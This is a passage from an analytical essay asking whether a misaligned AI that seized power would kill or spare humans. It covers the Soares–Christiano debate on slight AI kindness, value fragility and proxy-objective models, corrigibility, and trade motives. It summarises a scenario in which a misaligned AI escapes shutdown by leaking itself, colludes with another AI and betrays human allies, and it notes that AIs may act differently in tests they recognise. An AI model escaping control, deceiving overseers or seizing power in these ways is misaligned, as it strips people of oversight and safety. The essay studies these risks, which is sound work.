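| Counts nearly all animals equally | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals |
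| Uploads everyone and never intervenes again | Whoever first masters the simulated world rules it permanently |

Soares contrasts all of these with acting on people's coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. He doesn't doubt that a superintelligence could work this out, but it would have to care about those preferences instead of the ones people state or reveal through their behaviour.

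The outcomes in the table are not equally bad. A world run forever on the values of the 2020s would be a great loss for the long-run future, but most people now alive might not mind it much. Creating the nematode paradise could kill everyone. So some of these kinds of care would be close enough to human values for people to survive, and even live fairly well, but not for the long-run future to go well.

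### A better use of the same trillionth

Soares's second objection could apply even to an AI with the right idea of what people want. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to rise above their present state and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would also teach it friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted.

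An AI that cares a little about humans might still remake them instead of letting them live as they like. Humans need few resources, which makes an AI more likely to spare them when it would otherwise use those resources elsewhere. This doesn't protect them from being remade, because that takes just as few. Suppose an AI has set aside a trillionth of its resources for humans, and values letting them live as they like at 10 and remaking them into something it finds more admirable at 11. It will remake them, because it can't do both to the same people. It could copy everyone and treat the two sets differently, but Soares was sceptical that humans would do even this for the aliens.

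For this reason Soares doubted that humans are even a millionth pseudokind. He thought that they are kind, but that their wish to help others is mixed with a wish to influence what those others become. If so, the argument from one species is somewhat weaker, because humans, the one species we have observed, aren't clearly pseudokind.

Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue in the supplement that giving an AI some human-like values is not the same as giving it all of them at a low weight, since its other preferences will distort any small preference it has about people.

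### Whether helpers listen

Christiano replied that ordinary helpers notice when the creatures they are helping object, and try something else. He granted that some utilitarians might, without reflection, "help" people in a way most of those people would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual. He said most people would ask the beneficiaries, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them. He thought it really misleading to suggest that avoiding murder takes a rare and precise form of care.

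Soares said he was picturing something less blatant, where creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He mentioned teenagers, many of whom have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. Christiano answered that this was a different question. He was claiming only that an AI wouldn't do something its beneficiaries considered as bad as death, not that it would extrapolate anyone's volition correctly. Attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve some idea of autonomy, and he thought that would be enough to keep the AI from killing everyone.

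Other commenters proposed an even simpler safeguard, leaving a weaker species alone if the helper is afraid of ruining it. For one of them, strict non-intervention was the first approximation to pseudokindness, and the difficult question was which outside influences would be acceptable after that.

History has examples of both kinds of helper. For more than a century, the Canadian government and churches took Indigenous children from their families and sent them to boarding schools to assimilate them. Many of the people involved believed they were helping, and the families' objections didn't stop them. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have often driven visitors away with arrows. India, by contrast, could easily overrun the island, but it bans visits and keeps boats several kilometres away.

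These cases suggest that Christiano is right about helpers who have no strong view of what the weak should become, but that Soares's worry applies to helpers who do. An AI that acquired many preferences about humans in training might well have such a view.

### Kindness after a long think

Oliver Habryka, who also replied to Christiano, thought an AI might start out with something like ordinary kindness and lose it on reflection. He compared "the preferences of existing weak agents" to the gods that people once made sacrifices to. Modern people who ignore the gods think the concept doesn't describe anything real, so they don't feel they have abandoned a value. Habryka thought "agent", "existing" and "preference" might look just as confused to a superintelligence. He also thought that after enough reflection he would probably not give special consideration to creatures just because they were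 already alive.

Christiano didn't believe that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had longer to think. Greenblatt also found this implausible, and expected most humans or aliens to want to preserve living beings who preferred not to die. Another commenter argued that an AI with anything like kindness would guide its own reflection towards something recognisably kind, because it wouldn't willingly adopt a way of thinking whose results would horrify it.

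That is a good reply if the AI can foresee where its reflection will lead. It is less convincing if the AI changes in small steps that each seem like an improvement. Soares thought well-meaning helpers could ruin the people they help in this way, and a mind could do the same to itself.

### How far each side moved

The exchange made Soares somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He wrote that preferences about existing agents may just be a common result when drives form at random. He thought this argument gave the possibility at least a one-in-a-thousand chance, and he wasn't sure what he would conclude. He also considered adding footnotes to his predictions that everyone would die, saying he didn't rule out someone later running simulations of those people.

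Earlier that year, he had already said an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But if the AI built an optimised imitation of humans, he didn't count that as survival. The two men therefore disagreed partly about which outcomes count as survival, and their predictions were closer than their slogans suggest.

Christiano kept his estimate that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of death than, for example, conflict between AIs, so the 50% is not an estimate of how likely an AI is to be kind. He also agreed that an AI might well care about humans in a way that conflicts with what they want, so people would not necessarily have good lives in the other half of cases. One commenter was concerned that readers would nonetheless take the estimate to mean an even chance of living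 happily for a long time, and worry too little.

Christiano wanted people who warn about AI to stop arguing so confidently that takeover means death. He thought a 50% chance of death would already make takeover a terrible gamble, and that insisting on 100% adds little to their case and makes them look unreasonable.

### The argument since 2023

In September 2024, soon after Yudkowsky's posts about sunlight and Arnault's $77 appeared on LessWrong, a user who thought the dispute was unresolved reposted much of it there and asked for better arguments. Several people replied that the original exchange was about minds in general, while the first very powerful AIs would probably develop from language models. A model trained on human writing can imitate roughly the range of kindness that people show in it, and further training to be helpful and harmless seems to push the model towards the kinder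 end.

Others answered that a language model's kind words are weaker evidence of a kind motive than a person's would be. The range of human behaviour is also less comforting than it sounds, since it includes Stalin as well as the Buddha. One commenter thought that much depends on how an AI becomes misaligned. Some care for people could easily remain if its goals are a distorted version of what its developers wanted, but there is little reason to expect any if its goals are unrelated to what anyone intended and the AI has been hiding them.

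When Yudkowsky and Soares's book revived the argument in 2025, a reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* called respect for the preferences of existing agents "a very narrow target in mind-space". The reader argued that if we had reason to expect this respect in an AI, the alignment problem would be 90% solved, since developers would only have to amplify it. Greenblatt replied that humans have some of this respect even though the target is supposedly narrow, and that an AI was reasonably likely to have a small amount by default. The reader thought this generalised too much from one example.

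The remark about amplifying a trace of care is a fair challenge, but such a trace could be common among AIs and still be hard to use. Developers would have to find it in the network and tell it apart from a drive to look caring, which they can't yet do reliably. An AI would also have to care far more about people to refrain from taking over than to spare them afterwards.

Another reader questioned whether humans respect the preferences of existing agents at all. The reader imagined a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality tells them to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, and who would object strongly if anyone interfered. The reader predicted that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention anyway. That seems right, and many of us would sympathise with that faction. But the intervention would be an attempt to save the children's lives,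 so it isn't much evidence that a slightly kind AI would kill us.

A third participant put the chance that AIs would spare people out of niceness at 25% at most, with a personal estimate much lower than that. This participant suspected that a vast AI might relate to us more as we relate to trees than to dogs. People can wish a tree well without knowing clearly what it would mean to respect its wishes. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike trees, can say that they don't want to die.

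Levin, in his 2026 reply to Greenblatt, doubted that an AI would care about humans just enough to kill billions but spare the rest. The AI would need a "Goldilocks-level" preference, strong enough to make it take power without killing but too weak to stop it from killing billions as a side effect. He also questioned whether a rogue AI would calculate at all. He argued that when current AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona. A powerful AI in that state might attack humanity even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so a slight concern for humans would do little to protect them.

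### A simple motive or a narrow one

In 2023, Soares identified what he thought was the crux of his disagreement with Christiano. Christiano seemed to think the human way of caring about others' preferences was simple or natural, so many different minds might arrive at it. Soares could believe that "grant all their wishes" was simple or natural, but he thought "do right by them in an intuitively reasonable way" was one narrow region in a wide space of possibilities.

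It is hard to test whether a value is "simple" or "narrow", because that depends on what a mind already understands. To an AI that has read millions of arguments about consent, "don't do to people what they would hate" may be a very simple idea. Understanding the idea doesn't motivate the AI to follow it, but it makes that motive easier to produce through training. Christiano's side therefore seems to have the stronger argument about bare survival, since an AI doesn't need a theory of human flourishing to notice that people don't want to die. Soares's side is stronger on whether people would live well, because an AI would then have to choose among many interpretations of what they want.

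Even leaving people alone, the simplest way to care a little about them, may be harder than it looks. It works on North Sentinel Island because outsiders aren't destroying the environment the islanders depend on. During a rapid industrial expansion by an AI, people left alone would die, and the quickest way to save them would be to move everyone into shelters, whether they agreed or not. An AI that took their objections seriously would have to persuade them or accept a longer delay to spare the Earth. An AI with only a trace of kindness might be unwilling to do either.

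## Whether small errors in values lead to large losses

Soares's belief that only a small share of the possibilities involve treating people well has an earlier form in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which argues that a future that doesn't inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". If he was right, an AI could share nearly all our values and still produce a future about as bad as one full of paperclips.

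### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, meaning our wish not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except this one. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, across as much of space as it can reach. Each replay might be wonderful, but the future would lack nearly everything else we might hope for.

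Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another mind makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't quite know whether this last mind is possible.

*Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, compares getting most of an AI's values right to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The comparison is a little too strong, because every digit of a phone number matters, while Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin everything.

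Yudkowsky would be happy with a galactic civilisation whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thinks such a civilisation will exist only if something wants it to. He argues that not every intelligent mind would eventually get bored, because a typical optimiser would explore just enough to find a good option and then stick with it. He considers the desire for novelty for its own sake a peculiarity that evolution happened to give us.

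The essay mostly states this conclusion and relies on his earlier writing for the arguments. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader thought it was an open question whether humans have any single value that critical. Another compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the function that the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions, and argued that if those parts were lost, anyone who knew the aim was to win at chess could work out something equally good. A third replied that if Deep Blue had loved the 8,000 parts for themselves, losing them would have been a disaster for it, whatever its programmers wanted. Humans seem more like this hypothetical Deep Blue. We enjoy music and friendship, and wouldn't accept a replacement that merely did whatever evolution selected them for.

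However, *Value is Fragile* is about the worth of the whole future, and an AI that lacked only boredom might not kill anyone. It would still have our other values, which presumably include a reluctance to murder people or force them to relive one moment forever. It could leave Earth to the people living there and fill the other galaxies with its favourite experience. Most of the value of our cosmic resources would be lost, but the people alive at the time might hardly notice. The AI would probably have to lack a different value for them to die.

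### When an AI's goals leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem mathematically. A human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The human gives an AI a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes. The AI then gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

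They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

This might not matter much if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the human ends up arbitrarily badly off. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states with a utility of at least *u* must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. This tends to hold when each increase in an attribute is worth less than the last, or uses more resources. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough to do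 serious damage. If both conditions hold, the result doesn't depend on how the AI optimises, as long as it keeps optimising the same proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the system optimises only for revenue and engagement quality, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes.

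To see how this could apply to a takeover, suppose people value health, comfort and freedom, and an AI has 12 units of resources to divide among the three. Freedom uses resources because free people travel, take up inefficient hobbies and need space. Each doubling of the resources for an attribute adds one point to its value, so the total value to people is

*U* = log₂ *h* + log₂ *c* + log₂ *f*, where *h* + *c* + *f* = 12.

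The AI's proxy includes health and comfort but leaves out freedom, which has 8 of the 12 units at the start.

| Health | Comfort | Freedom | AI's proxy | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.17 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.64 | 5.64 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 5.17 | −0.48 |

At first the AI makes people better off, until they reach the best possible arrangement at four units each. But the AI has no reason to stop there. The last step in the table raises its proxy by only 0.25 points and makes people worse off by 5.4. As freedom approaches zero, their losses grow without limit.

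If something prevented freedom from falling below 2 units, the AI would stop at the fourth row, and people would still be better off than at the start. So the outcome for people depends heavily on how bad the minimum is.

The people in the last row are also alive, healthy and comfortable. As long as the AI's proxy includes the health and comfort of people who already exist, the AI has to keep them alive, because both require being alive. If the proxy leaves out freedom, they live in luxury but as captives. Everyone dies only if the proxy leaves out their survival and everything that depends on it.

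Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The AI could leave every attribute outside the proxy as it found it. In this example, it would then do nothing, since all the resources are already in use. Alternatively, humans could watch what happens and change the proxy or switch the AI off. Here, they would stop it at four units each. This second remedy can produce steady improvement if the AI wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond, but it fails after a takeover because people can no longer change the proxy or switch the AI off. The first remedy could still work, but only if the AI wanted to leave things alone, including things nobody thought to mention.

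### A missing value or a wrong weight

Now suppose the AI does value freedom but gives it weight *w* instead of the correct weight of 1. It maximises log₂ *h* + log₂ *c* + *w* log₂ *f*, so it allocates 12*w*/(2 + *w*) units to freedom.

| Weight on freedom | Units for freedom | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.72 | 5.99 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 5.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 4.22 |
| 0 | 0 | No lower limit |

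An AI that cares half as much about freedom as it should leaves people only slightly worse off than a perfect AI would. If it gives freedom a tenth of the correct weight, the result is bad but not disastrous. So in this example, leaving a value out is far worse than getting its weight wrong.

Whether a small error in an AI's values leads to a large loss depends on whether the things it values have diminishing returns. If returns are linear, giving freedom a weight of 0.9 when health and comfort have a weight of 1 would be as bad as giving it no weight, because the AI would always do better by moving resources from freedom to health or comfort.

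Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* all omit a value, but he has sometimes made a broader claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if we had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value an AI created from the mutated definition would fall rapidly. That may be true of some mutations, but the weights in the table could change quite a lot with little loss to anyone.

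An AI can also go badly wrong by valuing something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can earn a large reward, *M*, by reaching a goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The agent passes through an intermediate state that helps it reach the goal but has no value in itself. If the proxy reward mistakenly gives that state a value of *M*/20, the best policy under that reward is to stay there forever. For example, if the agent needs 1,000 steps to reach the goal each time, pursuing the goal earns an average of *M*/1,000 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 50 times as much.

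This agent gives the goal exactly the right value and never reaches it. Similarly, an AI might care about human flourishing as much as we do, but also have a slight liking for gathering resources, left over from tasks where that was useful. If there were always more resources to gather, it might never spend any on people.

### Faces without noses

Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), doubts that training would produce an AI that lacks a value like boredom, as in Yudkowsky's example. Someone writing down human values from memory could easily forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. But an AI trained on many photographs almost never produces a face without a nose. Grace suspects that Yudkowsky's argument suited 2009, when the plan seemed closer to writing values down, and that people haven't revised the conclusion since.

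If AIs learn values as well as they learn faces, we should expect many small errors and few complete omissions. The table of weights suggests that small errors can be fairly harmless. Grace also finds it hard to describe values that are close enough to ours for training to produce them but would still be an absolute disaster. For example, an AI that valued satisfaction very slightly more than joy seems unlikely to ruin the universe.

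Human values also span a range. People would probably disagree somewhat even with unlimited time to think, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. An AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse for you than putting some other person in charge. Grace adds that society also copes with people well outside that range, because it is usually in their interest to behave. That incentive would be weaker for a very capable AI, and would probably disappear once it had taken over.

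The comparison with faces has a weakness, though, because an AI that generates a face aims for a typical one, while an AI that optimises the future looks for whatever scores highest by its values, however unusual. This is more like searching every possible image for the one that a face-recognition system rates as most face-like, which may not look like a face to us at all. We would notice that immediately, but we are much worse at recognising a bad future from a description.

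Photographs of faces also show noses, but the scores used to train an AI may not depend on freedom at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that advertising revenue is easy to measure, while a community's well-being is extremely hard to measure. An AI would learn from its training text what freedom is and how much people care about it. But if its scores never depended on anyone's freedom, the later stages of training would give it no reason to care. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for values that the training covers well. Grace accepts that the argument doesn't apply to an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, since its real values could be almost anything.

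### Near misses among humans

One reader in the 2009 discussion thought the problem Yudkowsky described might be worse than he realised, because values also differ between humans ("a lot of room for variance within that human dot"). A future that faithfully preserved human values might still horrify many humans. Carlsmith develops this into a dilemma in *An even deeper atheism* (2024).

The theoretical case for fragility relies on a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Two sets of values can agree in every familiar situation but disagree in extreme ones. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs,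 on opposite sides of the map.

The argument that small errors in values lead to large losses ought to apply to people as well. Carlsmith has friends who think a universe that repeated the same bliss forever would be fine, and others who don't mind whether pleasant experiences are real. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they got their way. Two utilitarians could agree about almost everything, yet one might want a universe filled with bliss and the other an empty universe, because the second cares only about preventing suffering. Selfish people's values conflict even more simply, because each person wants good things for themselves. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you shouldn't trust yourself after reading a book that changes your mind slightly.

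Small differences in values may be less dangerous than the theory implies. Or the theory may be right, in which case any person or machine that gained total power would be a concern. Humans might also all converge on much the same values if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI if they ruled the universe, both at not killing everyone and at making the future a nice place to live.

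Survival seems to require much less similarity in values than a perfect future does. Most people who disagree about the ideal universe still wouldn't kill each other to build it. But humans also have a lot in common that an AI may lack, so we can't use the differences that are safe between humans to judge how far an AI's values could safely differ from ours.

Carlsmith also points out that people have always lived together without relying on identical values. They rely partly on laws, shared norms and a balance of power, so they don't have to trust their neighbours with absolute power. A commenter on the essay added that if everyone with slightly different values were a threat, we should object to ordinary population growth. But a balance of power protects only those who have some power, so humans could still die out even if a hundred AIs with different pointless goals kept one another in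 check.

### Refusing power instead of sharing our values

In a 2025 essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, Carlsmith hopes developers can avoid the problem by building AIs that reject dangerous actions. He wants them to build a corrigible AI, which may have odd or flawed motives but follows instructions, accepts being shut down and doesn't seize power.

He uses two AIs to illustrate how flawed the motives could be. One refuses to lie because it values honesty. The other values "schmonesty", an alien concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if one of those cases comes up and leads it to do something terrible. We may reasonably trust two people even if they disagree about what honesty requires in bizarre hypothetical cases.

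Carlsmith argues that this kind of motive can tolerate errors because the AI uses it to classify actions instead of maximising it. A system with a strange concept of a cat may still recognise nearly every photograph of one, but the strangeness matters much more if we ask for the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out lying and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest possible action.

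The more chances the AI has to go wrong, the more reliable the sorting has to be. If it had 1,000 independent opportunities to seize power and rejected each with 99.9% probability, it would have only a 37% chance of rejecting them all. Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies of an AI went rogue after seeing something unusual, the rest would help stop them. This would work for isolated failures, but copies of an AI share the same flaws, so a situation that confused one might confuse them all.

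Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigibility is a better aim for now than an AI with perfect values, but they expect the attempt to fail. They think a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it was more intelligent and had more options. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of their book, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their core argument as the claim that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind does little to help predict what it will want in new circumstances. Someone watching our ancestors evolve, for example, could hardly have foreseen a taste for ice cream or for sex with contraception. Until people invented contraception, the difference between wanting sex and wanting children had much less effect on how many children they had. An AI's new technologies could expose differences between schmonesty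 and honesty in the same way.

Carlsmith replies that the change in circumstances needn't be so large. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it had no realistic way to seize power, then test and train it at its new level before trusting it with more. He also thinks an AI that wanted power might still decide against taking it, out of aversion to the means or fear of failing. This argument is more convincing for AIs of intermediate ability, which would find takeover difficult and are the ones he mainly has in mind. He calls depending on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives extremely dangerous, and wants developers to find an alternative quickly.

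An AI that takes over has not refused power, but it might still refuse to kill. Its version of "don't kill people" could be very different from ours and still protect everyone, as long as it gave the right answer in the situations the AI met while expanding, even if it gave absurd answers elsewhere.

In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that the 2025 book doesn't put much emphasis on the old fragility thesis because current technology is too crude to produce "that kind of close miss". He expects an AI whose values look roughly right in training but turn out to be completely different when it has more options, rather than one that cares about love, happiness and novelty but forgets music and freedom. Grace also doubts that an AI would share all our values but one, but thinks that AIs could do better than that, while Yudkowsky thinks they would do much worse.

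### Why a near-best future is a smaller target

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider a much higher standard than survival in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025). They assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has a value of 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, if its value is above 0.9.

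Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most of us would be delighted with this future, but they doubt that it is even mostly great.

The common-sense utopia could fall far short of the best possible future partly because of its size, since a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation confined to our solar system. It might also treat digital minds as property, or give them all a vote and soon leave humans a tiny minority. Its people might choose constant bliss when achievement and friendship are what matter, or the reverse. In any of these cases, the people living there might not feel that anything was wrong.

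Forethought's essay models the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. Its average score is a respectable 0.78, but its value is

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.02.

The third score, 0.03, removes nearly all the value. If it were 0.9, the product would be about 0.64 instead of about 0.02. Several minor flaws can also combine to cause a large loss. For six equal scores to give a product of 0.9, each would have to be above 0.98.

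If the value were the average of the scores instead of their product, the same future would be worth 0.78 and the one bad score would matter much less. Much of the fragility that the model is supposed to explain therefore comes from the assumption that the scores multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a single problem, such as chronic pain or severe depression, can leave a life far short of the best lives even if it goes well in every other respect. But many people with chronic pain have lives worth much more than 2% of a painless one. Multiplication may be right for some factors, such as whether anyone is conscious, and too harsh for others.

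Even so, an AI could care enough to keep everyone alive but far too little to bring about eutopia. Keeping people alive might take one part in 60 billion of the AI's resources, if doing so delays the AI by a month. If value is proportional to the resources that go to good ends, a near-best future takes at least 90% of the AI's resources, more than 50 billion times as much.

Humans in full control might well fail to reach eutopia too, so this failure isn't specific to AI takeover. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one can also still be good to live in. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future worth one part in 100,000 of the best as barren or hollow. Our own world with all harm and pain removed might be worth only about that much, and most people would be very glad to have it.

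### Close by what measure

We can compare an AI's values with ours by which values it has, how it weighs them, how it behaves in the situations it is likely to meet, or what future it finally produces. An AI can be very close to us by one of these measures and very far from us by another.

Suppose humans have 100 values. One AI shares 99 of them, gives them the same weights we do, and lacks only our objection to killing people who are in the way. Another AI shares only that objection, which includes killing people as a side effect, and otherwise wants to fill the universe with paperclips.

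| Measure | AI that lacks only the objection to killing | AI that has only the objection to killing |
|---|---|---|
| List of values | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Weights | All correct but one | Nearly all wrong |
| Behaviour when people are in the way | Kills them | Works around them |
| Outcome for people now alive | Death | Survival, perhaps in poor conditions |
| Outcome for the long-run future | Possibly rich and varied | Mostly paperclips |

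The first AI is a very near miss when judged by its list of values and their weights, and the second is hardly close. Anyone who wanted to survive the takeover would choose the second. Someone who cared only about the next billion years might choose the first, and could reasonably consider it better aligned.

The example is artificial, because an AI that shared all our other values would care about people and so have many reasons not to kill them. Counting values is also rather arbitrary. We could count freedom as one value or as five, and an AI that lacked it would seem closer to sharing our values if we counted it as one.

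Behaviour is easier to check than the rest. Developers can put an AI in many situations and see what it does. But they can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world, and an AI that recognises a staged one may behave differently. So an AI could behave as they hoped in every test, and they still wouldn't know how it would treat people who were in its way.

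## Reasons to keep humans that require no care for them

An AI that doesn't care about people at all might still keep them as part of a trade with other powerful beings, just as a sitter who dislikes cats might look after one for the fee. Greenblatt thinks such trade is one of two motives that could lead an AI to spare people. If humans survived for a reason like this, their survival wouldn't show that the AI's values were close to ours. How long they lasted and how well they lived would depend on what the AI was getting in return.

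### Workers and specimens

An AI that had just taken over might need people to run the power stations, mines and chip factories until robots could do it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. The AI would have to treat the people it needed well enough that they kept working, which might mean keeping them and their families comfortable. It would have no such reason to look after anyone whose work it didn't need.

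In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't ask for payment.

Comparative advantage, which people sometimes cite in reply, doesn't guarantee that a person's work is worth more than the land and energy that keep the person alive. Under this economic principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but it assumes that both go on existing and keep what they own. A horse could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but farmers could do more with the money they had been spending on its feed. An AI that controlled all the land would face a similar choice about whether to keep supporting humans.

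A commenter on Soares's essay objected that it left out the value humans might have for science. An AI that expected to meet other evolved species might want to know how such minds work, and humans would be the best example it had. But it would need only a sample of humans, and how it treated them would depend on what it was studying. An AI interested in how societies develop might leave a community alone for centuries, while one interested in pain would hurt its subjects. The AI would lose interest once it had learned what it wanted, and for many questions stored brains, like the scans in AI 2027, would work as well as living people.

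### A bargain over space

An AI may also leave people alone because they can still fight back. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* follows Agent-4, the misaligned AI from AI 2027, in a world where its developer has two close American rivals. The US president orders the developer to shut Agent-4 down after tests suggest that it is misaligned. By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. It then leaks itself onto the internet and offers to help dozens of governments, more than a dozen of which start using it. The United States relies on Elara-3, a rival company's AI that is aligned.

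By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to drone swarms and missiles and are working on biological weapons. But they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over, and Elara-3 will soon be far more capable than they are. They hope for a world war, but when Iran attacks an American company's data centre, the United States limits its retaliation. So the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. They care little about Earth and will leave it alone if they can have most of space. The three AIs agree on 50% of space for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4, and 25% for Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies.

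For the misaligned AIs, a guaranteed three quarters of space is much better than a 10% chance of all of it. They get more than their strength justifies because Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths from a war and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. If it had valued space linearly and ignored the deaths, it should have refused, since even an 80% chance of winning all of space is worth more than a guaranteed quarter.

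People do very well in this scenario. They keep Earth, receive a basic income, and eventually settle other galaxies, though they lose three quarters of what they could have reached. Humans and their AI keep real power, so this isn't a full takeover. But Agent-4 is no kinder than in the race ending of AI 2027, where its successors killed everyone. It spares Earth mainly because attacking it would probably fail, though the scenario also changes some other assumptions, such as making alignment slightly easier.

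A bargain like this lasts only as long as something enforces it. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises once nobody could punish it for breaking them. The three AIs in the scenario have the same worry about one another, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, and arrange for it to run on most of the world's AI chips. Making suitable chips takes nearly a year, during which governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Even at the end, the AIs are only fairly sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they tried to give it.

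The Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes helped the misaligned AIs but have no such guarantee. They discover too late that their AIs have betrayed them, and the American side overthrows them. The AIs needed these allies to build up a threat, but no longer need them after the deal.

The scenario's author thinks the deal could also plausibly have collapsed, leading to world war and an attempted takeover. The author chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises his group runs.

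### Selling humans to aliens

Even if nobody on Earth could resist it, an AI might expect a reward from someone else for keeping humans. Soares agrees that it could plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens it met later. He also mentioned that aliens might pay to put us in a zoo. A commenter wondered why aliens would be more likely to want this than the AI itself, then suggested that there may be many alien civilisations, so some could want humans even if the average one didn't.

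The AI might have to wait a long time for a buyer. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have conquered Earth. If the AI and the aliens set out towards each other today at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. Keeping people alive for that long would mean maintaining a habitat for some two million generations, while stored scans would need much less upkeep. So unless the buyers would pay a lot more for a living population, the prospect of a sale is mainly a reason to keep records.

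The buyers would decide what happened to the people after the sale. Kind aliens might revive them and give them somewhere pleasant to live. But Soares points out that the buyers might have purposes of their own and twist people into whatever kind of creature they prefer.

### Trade without contact

Some possible buyers are too far away for any message to reach them. Acausal trade is the idea that an AI could trade with them anyway.

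Suppose Ana and Ben each live near the grave of the other's mother. They can't contact each other and will never visit, but each knows exactly how the other thinks. Ben will look after the grave near him only if he predicts that Ana is looking after the one near her. Ana knows this, so she looks after it. If Ben would look after the grave near him regardless, or couldn't predict what Ana would do, her work would gain her nothing.

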